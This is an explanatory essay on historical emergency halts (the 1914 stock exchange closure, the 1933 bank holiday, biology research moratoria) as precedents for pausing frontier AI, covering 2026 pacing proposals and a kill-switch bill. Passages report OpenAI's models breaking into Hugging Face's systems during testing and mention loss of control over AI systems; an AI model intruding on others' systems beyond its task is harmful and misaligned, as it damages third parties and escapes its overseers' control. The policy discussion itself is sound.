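# Emergency halts in other industries as precedents for pausing AI

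## What an emergency halt is, and why one is proposed for AI

An emergency halt is an order or agreement that stops an activity at short notice because continuing might cause serious harm. Governments and industries have halted share trading, airline flights, nuclear reactors, medicines and laboratory research this way. In 2026 many of the people who build the most advanced artificial intelligence asked for a way to slow their own work. Most of the practical experience with such measures comes from halts in other industries.

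The request came on 28 July 2026, in a short public statement titled *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The "frontier" is the most capable AI models of the time. The signatories, all employees of AI companies, wrote that the leading firms believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They argued that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing development across the whole frontier.

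The list had 1,134 names on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and later reached 1,386. The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. The signatories were a small share of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces Andrew Trask's count, which put them at 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind.

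Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026) that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Pacing means choosing a speed, and Amodei (2026) wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it does not mean halting the training of models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legal speed limits. Others want a stop, including Lifland (2026), who argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown.

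Emergency halts matter even to people who only want pacing, because governments are likely to impose a halt if nobody has worked out a gentler option. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects that frightened policymakers without such an option would shut down a laboratory or two, or ban new models outright. Danny Sawyer of Google signed the statement for much the same reason. Sawyer thought deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred a plan to a panicked response, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. One form of pacing on Leicht's list, a "safety gate" that a developer must clear before going further, is also close to a halt already.

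Critics responded quickly. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the chief executives who had signed: "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web also reported the suspicion that large firms want rules that keep smaller rivals out. Sinofsky is partly right, because a firm can stop itself for a while, as OpenAI did that July when it paused its own model training after its models broke into another company's systems. But a firm can't make its competitors stop, and the signatories were asking for help with that.

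Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, complained by contrast that the statement was too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge was safe, the authorities would close it immediately. This is an argument from precedent, so its strength depends on how closely AI resembles bridges.

### The 2023 pause letter and the coordinated pausing scheme

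In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The prominent researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it. Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company who did, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*

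No leading laboratory paused. That May the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, which Time printed in full, ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They requested no restrictions in it. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever that work outpaced its safety procedures. Meta and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that they would stop development in certain critical cases. In a later letter, the Office of Sen. Sanders accused the companies of betraying their promises. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went beyond a six-month pause and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

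Amodei has since said that the 2023 proposal "made little sense back then", because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive or to carry out cyberattacks, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous models. Amodei thinks an extra year or two to study today's models would be worthwhile. Amodei runs a company that the 2023 letter would have halted, and so is not a neutral judge, but it is fair to ask how the extra time would be used in any halt.

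Later in 2023 two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a pause that would start only when a test found something. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to design biological weapons.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models and publishes no related research.
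3. Other developers learn of the failure, and they pause their own similar models and related publications.
4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed and puts safety measures in place. An outside body should probably oversee this.
5. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold that set off the pause.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with each other, all submit to the same auditor, or obey a law. They thought the shared auditor came closest to being both useful and achievable, and they warned that an agreement among competitors might break antitrust law. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Their paper doesn't define how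 dangerous is "sufficiently" dangerous, or how to measure whether two models are similar. Without those definitions, a developer would not know when to stop or what to switch off.

### The parts of a halt

Every emergency halt has a trigger, which is the event, measurement or finding that sets it off, and someone with the authority to decide whether to halt. Its scope is what must stop and what may continue. It also has a duration and exit criteria, which are the conditions under which the activity may resume.

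The AI proposals show why a halt's duration should not be confused with its exit criteria. The 2023 letter set a minimum duration, and a pause of that kind can end while the danger remains. The 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence has exit criteria but no date, so the ban can last for as long as people disagree about whether "broad scientific consensus" exists. A halt that covers a whole class of activity, usually for months or years, is commonly called a moratorium.

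In a standby halt, the trigger, the decision-maker and the procedure are set in advance. In an improvised halt, officials or companies work these out as the danger unfolds, often using a law written for another purpose. The US government improvised in 2026 when it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would create a standby halt for AI. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow them or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order either step after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The triggers listed in TechRepublic's *House Bill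 Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* include a loss of control over a system and unintended system conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Defying a shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that took more than $100 million of computing to train, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

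Preparing a halt in advance means guessing what the warning will look like. A trigger of 10 deaths is easy to verify, but the halt would come only after those people had died. Alaga and Schuett would act on a failed test, before any harm. That could save more lives, but it would also produce more false alarms and more arguments about whether the test meant anything.

The scope of an AI halt depends heavily on whether it applies to development or deployment. Developers make a model by training it, which means using large amounts of data to set its weights, the numbers that make it up. Training takes compute, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. A development halt stops the training or improvement of models, while a deployment halt stops people from offering or using existing ones. Either can happen without the other, and many advocates of pacing want to slow development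 while customers go on using existing models. For example, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their compute, let an independent auditor check the figures, and then shift compute from improving models to safety research and serving customers.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model. A company that keeps the weights to itself and sells access over the internet can cut that access off, but developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, cannot take back the copies. Alaga and Schuett therefore wanted companies in their scheme not to release frontier models openly. But days before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, 235 companies had signed a letter defending open weights, arguing that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Willison (2026), in *Open letters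 about AI development*, describes the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits.

### Speed and legitimacy

One way to compare halts as different as a closed stock exchange and a grounded aircraft is by speed, meaning the time from the warning to the order and the time from the order to compliance. The two intervals are worth separating because delays in them have different causes. Before the order, people argue about the evidence and about who is in charge. Afterwards, the obstacles are mostly practical, such as finding somewhere to land aircraft already in the air.

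It is not always obvious when to start timing the response to an emergency. Nolan reported that when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. During those days, OpenAI could switch the models off but did not know that they were responsible.

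The other measure is legitimacy, meaning whether the halt has a basis in law, whether the people it stops accept it, and whether it survives a court challenge. A halt can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, companies may all obey a voluntary halt that has no legal force, or fight a lawful order for years.

Proposals to slow AI ran into this problem at once. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted much of Amodei's case about the dangers of a commercial race but asked whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning. Vice President JD Vance was also suspicious, saying that so many AI companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). The White House settled for self-regulation. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google,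 Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord there on controls and outside auditing, which President Trump called "morally binding", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It is unclear how well the accord would restrain a company that changed its mind.

Alaga and Schuett observed that a purely voluntary pause can adapt quickly to a new danger, because public expectations often change faster than a contract or a law. They still ranked it last of their four versions of a pause because nobody could enforce it.

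### What past halts can and cannot show

People tend to remember the dramatic halts. Stoppages that ended quietly the same afternoon leave little trace, as do warnings that officials ignored without consequence. The well-known cases are therefore unrepresentative, and no one can work out from them how often emergency halts succeed. They can make halts look better or worse than they are, depending on whether the famous ones are known for preventing disasters or for wasting money.

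The harm a halt prevents is rarely visible. If regulators ground an aircraft type and no more crash, the grounding may have saved hundreds of people or none. The costs are much easier to see, because airlines and passengers can add them up.

A sensible halt can look foolish afterwards. Suppose engineers find a fault with a one-in-twenty chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and a halt costing $100 million would prevent it. The expected damage is $500 million, five times the cost of the halt, so they should stop. But nineteen times out of twenty, nothing would have gone wrong even without the halt, and critics will say the $100 million was wasted. It is fairer to judge the decision by what the people making it could have known at the time. Some halts are still mistakes by that standard. If the chance were one in two hundred, the expected damage would be $50 million, half the cost of the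 halt, but in a real emergency people seldom know which of these situations they are in.

Case histories are much better evidence about how halts work. Records can show when the warning arrived, who ordered the halt and under what law, the conditions for restarting, and who paid. One well-documented case can refute a claim that something is impossible, such as the claim that a large industry could never stop within a day. The most informative cases are probably those in which two authorities saw the same evidence and only one ordered a halt, though the two usually differed in other ways too.

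## Closing the stock exchange in 1914 and the banks in 1933

Two of the earliest large emergency halts were in American finance. The New York Stock Exchange closed on 31 July 1914, as the First World War began, and did not fully reopen for four and a half months. In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country, and the sound ones began to reopen a week later. Officials and bankers had to improvise both closures, and they argued during the panic about who could order them. Modern stock markets, by contrast, halt trading automatically when prices fall sharply.

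### The threat to American gold

In 1914 the United States was on the gold standard, so anyone with a claim on an American bank could demand payment in gold. Europeans owned large amounts of American shares and bonds. If they sold these in New York to pay for the war, they would receive cheques on American banks, exchange the cheques for gold and ship it home. The banks owed far more than they held in gold. Congress had created a central bank, the Federal Reserve, in December 1913 for emergencies like this, but its regional banks had not opened yet.

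The exchange rate showed how serious the threat was. A British pound normally cost about $4.87, the ratio between the gold values of the two currencies. Once the price passed about $4.88, it was cheaper to pay a debt in London by shipping gold than by buying pounds. *Birth of the Federal Reserve* (Silber 2003) reports that the pound cost $4.98 at the end of July and that dealers were quoting more than $6 within days. Only the danger and cost of shipping it in wartime held back gold exports.

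Meanwhile, the Vienna and Berlin exchanges closed on 29 July, the Paris exchange on 30 July and the London exchange on the morning of 31 July. New York was about to become the only major market where frightened investors could still sell.

### Who closed the exchange

Share prices fell by about 8% on 30 July, but the leading bankers advised waiting another day. Henry Noble, the exchange's president, described the next morning in *The New York Stock Exchange in the Crisis of 1914* (1915). The exchange's Governing Committee met at nine o'clock and kept a telephone line open to a meeting of bankers, who had asked it to wait for their decision. Noble's staff told the employee who rang the opening gong at ten not to touch it without orders. At a quarter to ten the bankers still had not decided, so the committee hung up and voted. Thirty-six of its 42 members were present, and a large majority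 chose to close the exchange, four minutes before it was due to open.

The committee acted under the exchange's own rules, as the governing body of a private association. Noble thought this let it move so fast. Government officials would have needed persuading, and if the exchange had been a corporation, an opponent could have asked a court to block the closure until it was too late to help.

Noble insisted that the exchange had closed without outside pressure. William McAdoo, the Treasury Secretary, recalled in his memoir that the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. telephoned at about 9:30 to ask whether the exchange should close, and promised that its governors would do whatever McAdoo thought best. McAdoo hesitated and then advised closing. William Silber, an economist at New York University, treats this advice as the pressure that shut the exchange. Kaza (2007), in a review titled *When Washington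 Shut Down Wall Street*, quotes the same passage to argue that financiers had made the decision and McAdoo merely went along with it.

Neither reading fits all the evidence. Noble doesn't mention McAdoo's advice, but reports that a leading bank president sent word at the last minute that closing would be a grave mistake, so the bankers had no common plan. McAdoo had no legal power to close the exchange. Probably the big brokerage firms had made up their minds overnight, as Noble says, and the Treasury's approval made it easier for them to act.

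### Silber's explanation, and doubts about it

The usual explanation is that the exchange closed to prevent a collapse in share prices. Noble believed that even half an hour of trading would have bankrupted brokers and then dragged down the banks that had lent to them. Silber is sceptical. The smaller Consolidated Stock Exchange opened for half an hour that morning. Of the six stocks that traded there, two rose, two did not move and two fell, the worst by 4.4%. But only a few hundred shares of each changed hands, and Europeans probably didn't send their orders there, so this is weak evidence of what would have happened on the main exchange.

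Silber (2007) argues in *The Great Financial Crisis of 1914* that the exchange was closed mainly to protect the country's gold. He describes two drains, an internal one of cash from the banks and an external one of gold to Europe. Emergency banknotes, allowed under a law that Congress widened on 4 August, dealt with the internal drain by giving Americans cash, but Europeans could not use them as gold. Closing the exchange dealt with the external drain by stopping Europeans from turning their shares into claims on gold. On this view, McAdoo kept the exchange shut into the autumn so that the Federal Reserve's regional banks could open safely, which they did on 16 November.

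Silber's book *When Washington Shut Down Wall Street* (2007) credits McAdoo's defence of gold payments with helping New York replace London as the world's financial centre. Closing the exchange was only part of that defence. According to NYU Stern, McAdoo also set up federal insurance for ships' cargoes, hoping that more exports would bring in gold.

The size of the closure's effect is uncertain. Kaza reports Silber's estimate that it prevented gold losses of up to $62 million a month, when New York's banks held $308 million in gold. But Silber also cites evidence that, before the exchange closed, Europeans had sold surprisingly few shares in United States Steel, the American company they held most widely. If they were not eager to sell, share prices might well have held up without the closure, but the closure would also have saved less gold. In the 2003 paper, Silber gave the emergency banknotes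 most of the credit for ending the crisis. Kaza's political objection is that the book includes too little about McAdoo's debts to the Morgan bank, which had once rescued his business career.

### Trading on New Street

Attempts to get round the halt began within days. On Monday 3 August a newspaper advertisement offered an "Emergency Stock Market". The head of the city's outdoor brokers disowned it the next day. Soon a few men were loitering in New Street, behind the exchange. A member of the Committee of Five, which ran the exchange during the closure, joked that this market was "four boys and a dog".

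The New Street market grew to about 35 brokers. *What Happened to Liquidity When World War I Shut the NYSE?* (Silber, 2003) reports that they traded between 8,000 and 12,000 shares on an average day in the autumn of 1914, and about 40,000 on the busiest days. The exchange had handled about 250,000 shares a day in the same stocks before it closed. Trading cost more on New Street, where the gap between the buying and selling price averaged 2.47% across 71 stocks, compared with 1.34% on the exchange.

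The committee couldn't abolish this market, so it tried to keep it small and quiet. It barred members of the exchange from trading there or processing trades for those who did. It asked banks not to use New Street prices to value the shares that secured their loans, and it persuaded the main newspapers not to print the prices regularly. The *Morning Telegraph*, which mostly covered theatre and horse racing, printed them anyway, and Silber found clippings of them in the committee's files.

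From 12 August the committee also ran an official outlet, where clerks matched buyers with sellers at or above the closing prices of 30 July. This worked while buyers were willing to pay those prices. When New Street prices fell below them, official trading almost stopped and sellers went to New Street instead. By late October New Street prices were nearly 9% below the July close. Silber's price series starts on 25 August, so it can't show how far shares would have fallen in the first weeks of the war. Bender and Schneider have since added much more New Street data from the nineteen-week closure.

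Noble admitted that New Street had done more good than harm, because people who badly needed cash could get it. Silber adds that this relieved the pressure to reopen the exchange. New Street had no facilities for clearing trades, so Europeans would have found it hard to use. It therefore helped Americans without doing much damage to the gold supply. The committee was lucky, since a market that European sellers could easily use would have defeated the purpose of the halt.

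### Reopening in stages

The exchange published no criteria for reopening and promised only "ample notice". While it was closed, its members settled about $100 million of share sales from 30 July that buyers had not yet paid for, nearly all of it by late September. Then American exports surged. In mid-November the pound fell below $4.90, by then the price above which shipping gold was worthwhile, and the main reason for the halt disappeared.

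The committee planned to resume bond trading on the floor on 23 November, but postponed it when an intermediary reported that a government official in Washington wanted a meeting first. The official had not asked for a meeting, but the exchange's leaders had still delayed reopening for a government with no formal power over them.

Trading resumed in bonds on 28 November, in shares with few foreign holders on 12 December, and in all other shares on 15 December. The committee set minimum prices to prevent a sudden panic from forcing a second closure, and kept minimums in force until April 1915. For the first group of shares, the minimums were on average two or three points below the July close.

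Much of the cost fell on people who had no say in the decision. The exchange kept its own staff on full pay, but most brokerage firms cut wages or dismissed clerks. A relief committee received more than 1,700 applications for work and found permanent jobs for about 700 people.

### From state bank holidays to a national one

The crisis of 1933 began with a halt that backfired. On 14 February the governor of Michigan declared a bank holiday, closing all the state's banks to stop one Detroit trust company from failing. Depositors elsewhere took this as proof that their own banks were unsafe and rushed to withdraw cash. Silber (2009), in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, calculates that the public's currency holdings rose by $1.78 billion, or more than 30%, between 8 February and 8 March.

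Each closure made depositors in other states more nervous. Maryland announced a holiday on 24 February. Indiana's governor refused to declare one, but a new state law let banks limit withdrawals to a tenth of 1%, which had much the same effect. By the night of 4 March every state had closed its banks or restricted them. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's gold reserves had also fallen to 24% of the relevant obligations, below the legal minimum of 40%.

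The banks were closed nationally only after a change of president. Herbert Hoover had lost the November 1932 election to Franklin Roosevelt but remained in office until 4 March 1933. Hoover's advisers urged him to close the banks, but he refused to act without Roosevelt's public endorsement, and Roosevelt maintained that he had no authority yet, according to Financial History (2023). Both men could see the run on the banks, but the question of who should take responsibility delayed the closure.

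On Sunday 5 March, the day after taking office, Roosevelt proclaimed a four-day halt to all banking, starting on Monday. He relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, a wartime statute that gave the president control over dealings in gold and foreign exchange. The country was at peace, and it was doubtful whether the act still gave him that control, let alone the power to shut every bank.

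Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act on Thursday 9 March, before the four-day bank holiday ended. The act approved the holiday retroactively and gave the president wide powers over banking during the emergency. The holiday's weak legal basis was enough for those few days because Congress was willing to fix it almost at once. A president facing a hostile or slow legislature could not have counted on such quick approval.

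### Sorting the banks

Roosevelt extended the holiday while the Treasury decided which banks could reopen. It licensed the banks it judged sound. For weaker banks, the new law let the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency, put in new capital. It also let the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, restrict a bank's business and appoint a conservator to protect its assets. When the licensing programme ended on 12 April, 4,215 banks with nearly $4 billion in deposits were still closed.

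On Sunday 12 March Roosevelt explained the plan in a fifteen-minute radio address. Licensed banks would open on Monday in the twelve cities that had a Federal Reserve Bank, on Tuesday in cities with a recognised clearing house, and from Wednesday in smaller places. He assured listeners that their money was safer in a reopened bank than under the mattress.

### Why depositors came back

On Monday people queued to put their money back. By the end of March they had returned $1.18 billion, two-thirds of the cash they had withdrawn since early February. When the stock exchange reopened on 15 March, the Dow Jones index of leading shares rose 15.34%, a one-day record. Trading had been stopped for nearly two weeks, so Silber tested whether ordinary price movements over the missed days could explain the jump. They probably couldn't, though the result for the Dow was only just statistically significant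 (t = 2.03). Broader indexes gave stronger results.

Other economists give the holiday less credit. *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run on the Dollar?* (Wigmore, 1987) examined how far fear of a devaluation had caused the crisis. Peter Temin and Barrie Wigmore later argued that shares recovered because Roosevelt let the dollar fall and committed himself to raising prices. Silber replies that they overlooked the jump in shares on 15 March, weeks before that policy was clear. The jump may have had other causes, since the *Chicago Tribune* also credited Roosevelt's plan to cut federal spending. The returning cash is better evidence that the holiday restored confidence, because paper dollars offer little protection against devaluation, and people who had hoarded them were probably afraid for their banks.

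It is harder to say what reassured depositors. Wigmore pointed out that officials had only days to judge the banks, with no clear standards and little current information. The social historian Frederick Lewis Allen thought the reopening might have failed if people had realised this, and gave much of the credit to Roosevelt's manner on the radio.

Silber argues that the government had in effect guaranteed every deposit in a reopened bank. The new law let the Federal Reserve Banks issue emergency currency against a wide range of bank assets. The Reserve Banks worried about losing money on loans against those assets, so on 11 March Roosevelt promised them by telegram that he would ask Congress to cover their losses. The public didn't know about the telegram, but newspapers reported that bankers believed the government was morally bound to back the banks it reopened. Silber thinks this implied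 guarantee satisfied the financiers and journalists who could have exposed an empty promise, while the radio address reached everyone else.

This makes the hasty inspections easier to understand. Francis Awalt, the acting Comptroller, recalled the reasoning that once the Federal Reserve agreed to a bank's reopening, it would have to support that bank fully. Michigan's shutdown had given depositors no new reason to trust their banks. The March licences did, because the authorities approving a bank would also have to help pay if they were wrong. The licences were probably more convincing because thousands of banks were still shut, which showed that officials were willing to refuse.

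## Research moratoria in biology since 1974

In July 1974 eleven American scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including a kind that the lead author had once planned to do. Unlike the bankers of 1914 and 1933, who had stopped business they understood well, these biologists stopped research before anyone knew whether it was dangerous. Their halt and the later ones modelled on it are the closest precedents for stopping the development of AI models and not just their sale.

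### The Berg letter

The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed how to put such DNA into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had earlier planned to take DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents and insert it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists warned that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg dropped the plan.

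The president of the National Academy of Sciences then asked Berg for advice on the hazards. Berg gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. On 26 July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. They asked scientists only to think carefully before cloning other animal DNA, and did not ask for limits on other biological research.

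The signatories admitted that they were judging a potential risk on little experimental evidence, and that some worthwhile experiments would be delayed or might never happen. They also proposed an international meeting early the next year as a way to end the moratorium.

Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this may mean only that no breach came to light. No law required anyone to comply, but the leaders of the field had signed the request, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA. Few laboratories could do the work, and most of them relied on the same funders and journals. A scientist who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the results and would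 have gained only a few months on everyone else.

### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

The promised meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with about 150 scientists from several countries and a few lawyers. They mostly discussed how to do the experiments safely. The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that scientists build containment into the design of each experiment and match it to the estimated risk.

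Containment could be physical, such as a ventilated hood or a sealed laboratory, or biological, using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Experiments ranged from minimal to high risk, with stricter precautions at each level. A few, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, remained off limits because no existing facility was safe enough. The conference replaced a general halt with separate decisions about particular cases, as the Treasury did when it sorted the banks in 1933.

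The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They are not a law, but institutions that NIH supports must follow them as a condition of its grants (NIH 2026). An institution that ignored them could lose its NIH funding, but a company that took no NIH money faced no such penalty. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposed replacing the guidelines after nearly 50 years with a policy covering all biohazards.

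NIH began relaxing the guidelines within a few years, as experiments went ahead without the feared accidents. Asilomar had meanwhile become a common example of scientists preventing a danger. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a study by Katja Grace that examined whether this story is true and what it could teach people worried about AI. It is hard to show that the moratorium prevented any harm, but it was still a reasonable decision in 1974, because nobody could rule out a serious accident and the delay was short.

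### The critics of Asilomar

Critics thought a small group of specialists had defined the problem to suit themselves. The organisers asked whether modified bacteria might escape and make people ill, but kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists had decided alone to impose the moratorium and to lift it. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a new laboratory for this work, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents to study them. The board eventually let the research go ahead with extra safeguards.

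The narrow agenda was probably also why the conference succeeded. Microbiologists already knew a lot about keeping germs inside a laboratory, so 150 people could agree on rules within a few days. They were unlikely to settle the ethics of altering human beings in the same time. But someone had to take up the questions they left out. The Cambridge board discussed a technical subject without seriously damaging the research, which counts against the idea that only specialists can run a halt like this.

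### The H5N1 pause of 2012

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In January 2012, after a public outcry, 39 flu researchers including Fouchier and Kawaoka announced that they would stop such transmission experiments for 60 days. Other work on the virus, such as tracking it in birds, continued.

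The 60 days were meant to give governments time to respond, but they needed longer. The researchers extended the pause until January 2013, and the US government issued new rules for work on certain pathogens on 21 February, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. In effect, the researchers had replaced a fixed duration with conditions for restarting. Scientists restarted first in countries whose governments had settled their conditions, while those with American funding had to wait.

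This halt also depended on a few specialised laboratories whose leaders had all signed on to it. It covered experiments but not publication, and both teams published their papers in mid-2012, so any competent virologist could read their methods by the time the pause ended.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

The U.S. government imposed the next halt in October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories that summer, including the possible exposure of dozens of workers to live anthrax. The White House stopped new federal funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The pause covered experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. The White House also asked scientists who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily.

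Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, later said that the pause had initially stopped 21 projects and that NIH had granted exceptions to ten of them. Five of those ten were on flu and five on MERS. In December 2017 NIH lifted the pause, and the government adopted a framework under which a panel in the Department of Health and Human Services would weigh the risks and benefits of the most dangerous proposals.

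Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, reports that the panel examined only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. The agencies that wanted to fund the research also decided which proposals to send to the panel. Britschgi adds that, even during the pause, NIH money supported gain-of-function work on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH has denied that this work met its definition of gain-of-function research. The argument became bitter after 2020 because some people believe that the COVID-19 pandemic began with a leak from that institute, while others think that the virus came from animals.

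### The 2025 order

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), an order to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research". A Biden administration oversight policy was due to take effect the next day, and universities had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The order gave officials 120 days to write a permanent policy. It covered any infectious agent or toxin, whereas the 2014 pause had covered three kinds of virus.

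NIH stopped taking applications for such research within two days. Its *Implementation Update* (2025), issued in June, ended support for covered projects that were in China or other countries of concern or had inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest. It allowed no exceptions and gave grant holders until the end of the month to search their own work for any covered research NIH had missed. In July NIH suspended 40 projects.

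The list drew criticism from almost all sides. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a prominent opponent of gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that officials in charge of virology had failed to report their riskiest projects. The list included bacterial and fungal research that posed little danger to the public, but hardly any work on viruses. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, objected that the suspended projects had already passed safety checks and that studying a pathogen does not necessarily make it stronger. Forty organisations complained in a letter led by the American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2025).

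In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH's leaders said that staff at the infectious disease institute had identified the projects that might qualify, but then used their own judgement to shorten the list. They said NIH's principal deputy director then ordered the staff to submit the full list. Ebright and the tuberculosis campaigners could both be right, because officials working from a vague definition could suspend harmless projects to be safe while dangerous ones went unreported.

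The White House released the permanent policy on 28 July 2026, nearly eleven months after its own deadline of 2 September 2025. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding research with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible pathogen or a revived extinct one, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent board reviews borderline proposals and should normally answer within 90 days.

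The policy also requires scientists to halt their own work. If they realise that their funded research may meet the definition, they must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they can lose their grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. Such a halt could be very fast, since the scientist doing the work makes the decision. But it relies on scientists noticing that their work meets the definition, which is unclear. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks that the possible readings "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. ASM (2026) warned that stopping such broad categories of research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

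Under the new policy, NIH kept every project it had flagged on hold until it could set its own detailed requirements and the review board was running (*USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the start was scheduled for mid-November 2026, and universities had until January 2027 to set up their review committees. By then, the temporary suspension had lasted more than a year, mostly because officials were slow to write the rules for ending it.

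The Congressional Research Service notes that federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research, apart from a programme that controls a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. Trump's order gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy for this research. The 2026 policy assigns the problem to a working group and states that only a new law could stop all such research. Institutions that take federal life-science money must report any dangerous work they do with other funding, but the government can only encourage other institutions to follow the rules. The policy also exempts most purely computational research, including the development of models that could help to design new organisms.

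### The gene-edited babies of 2018

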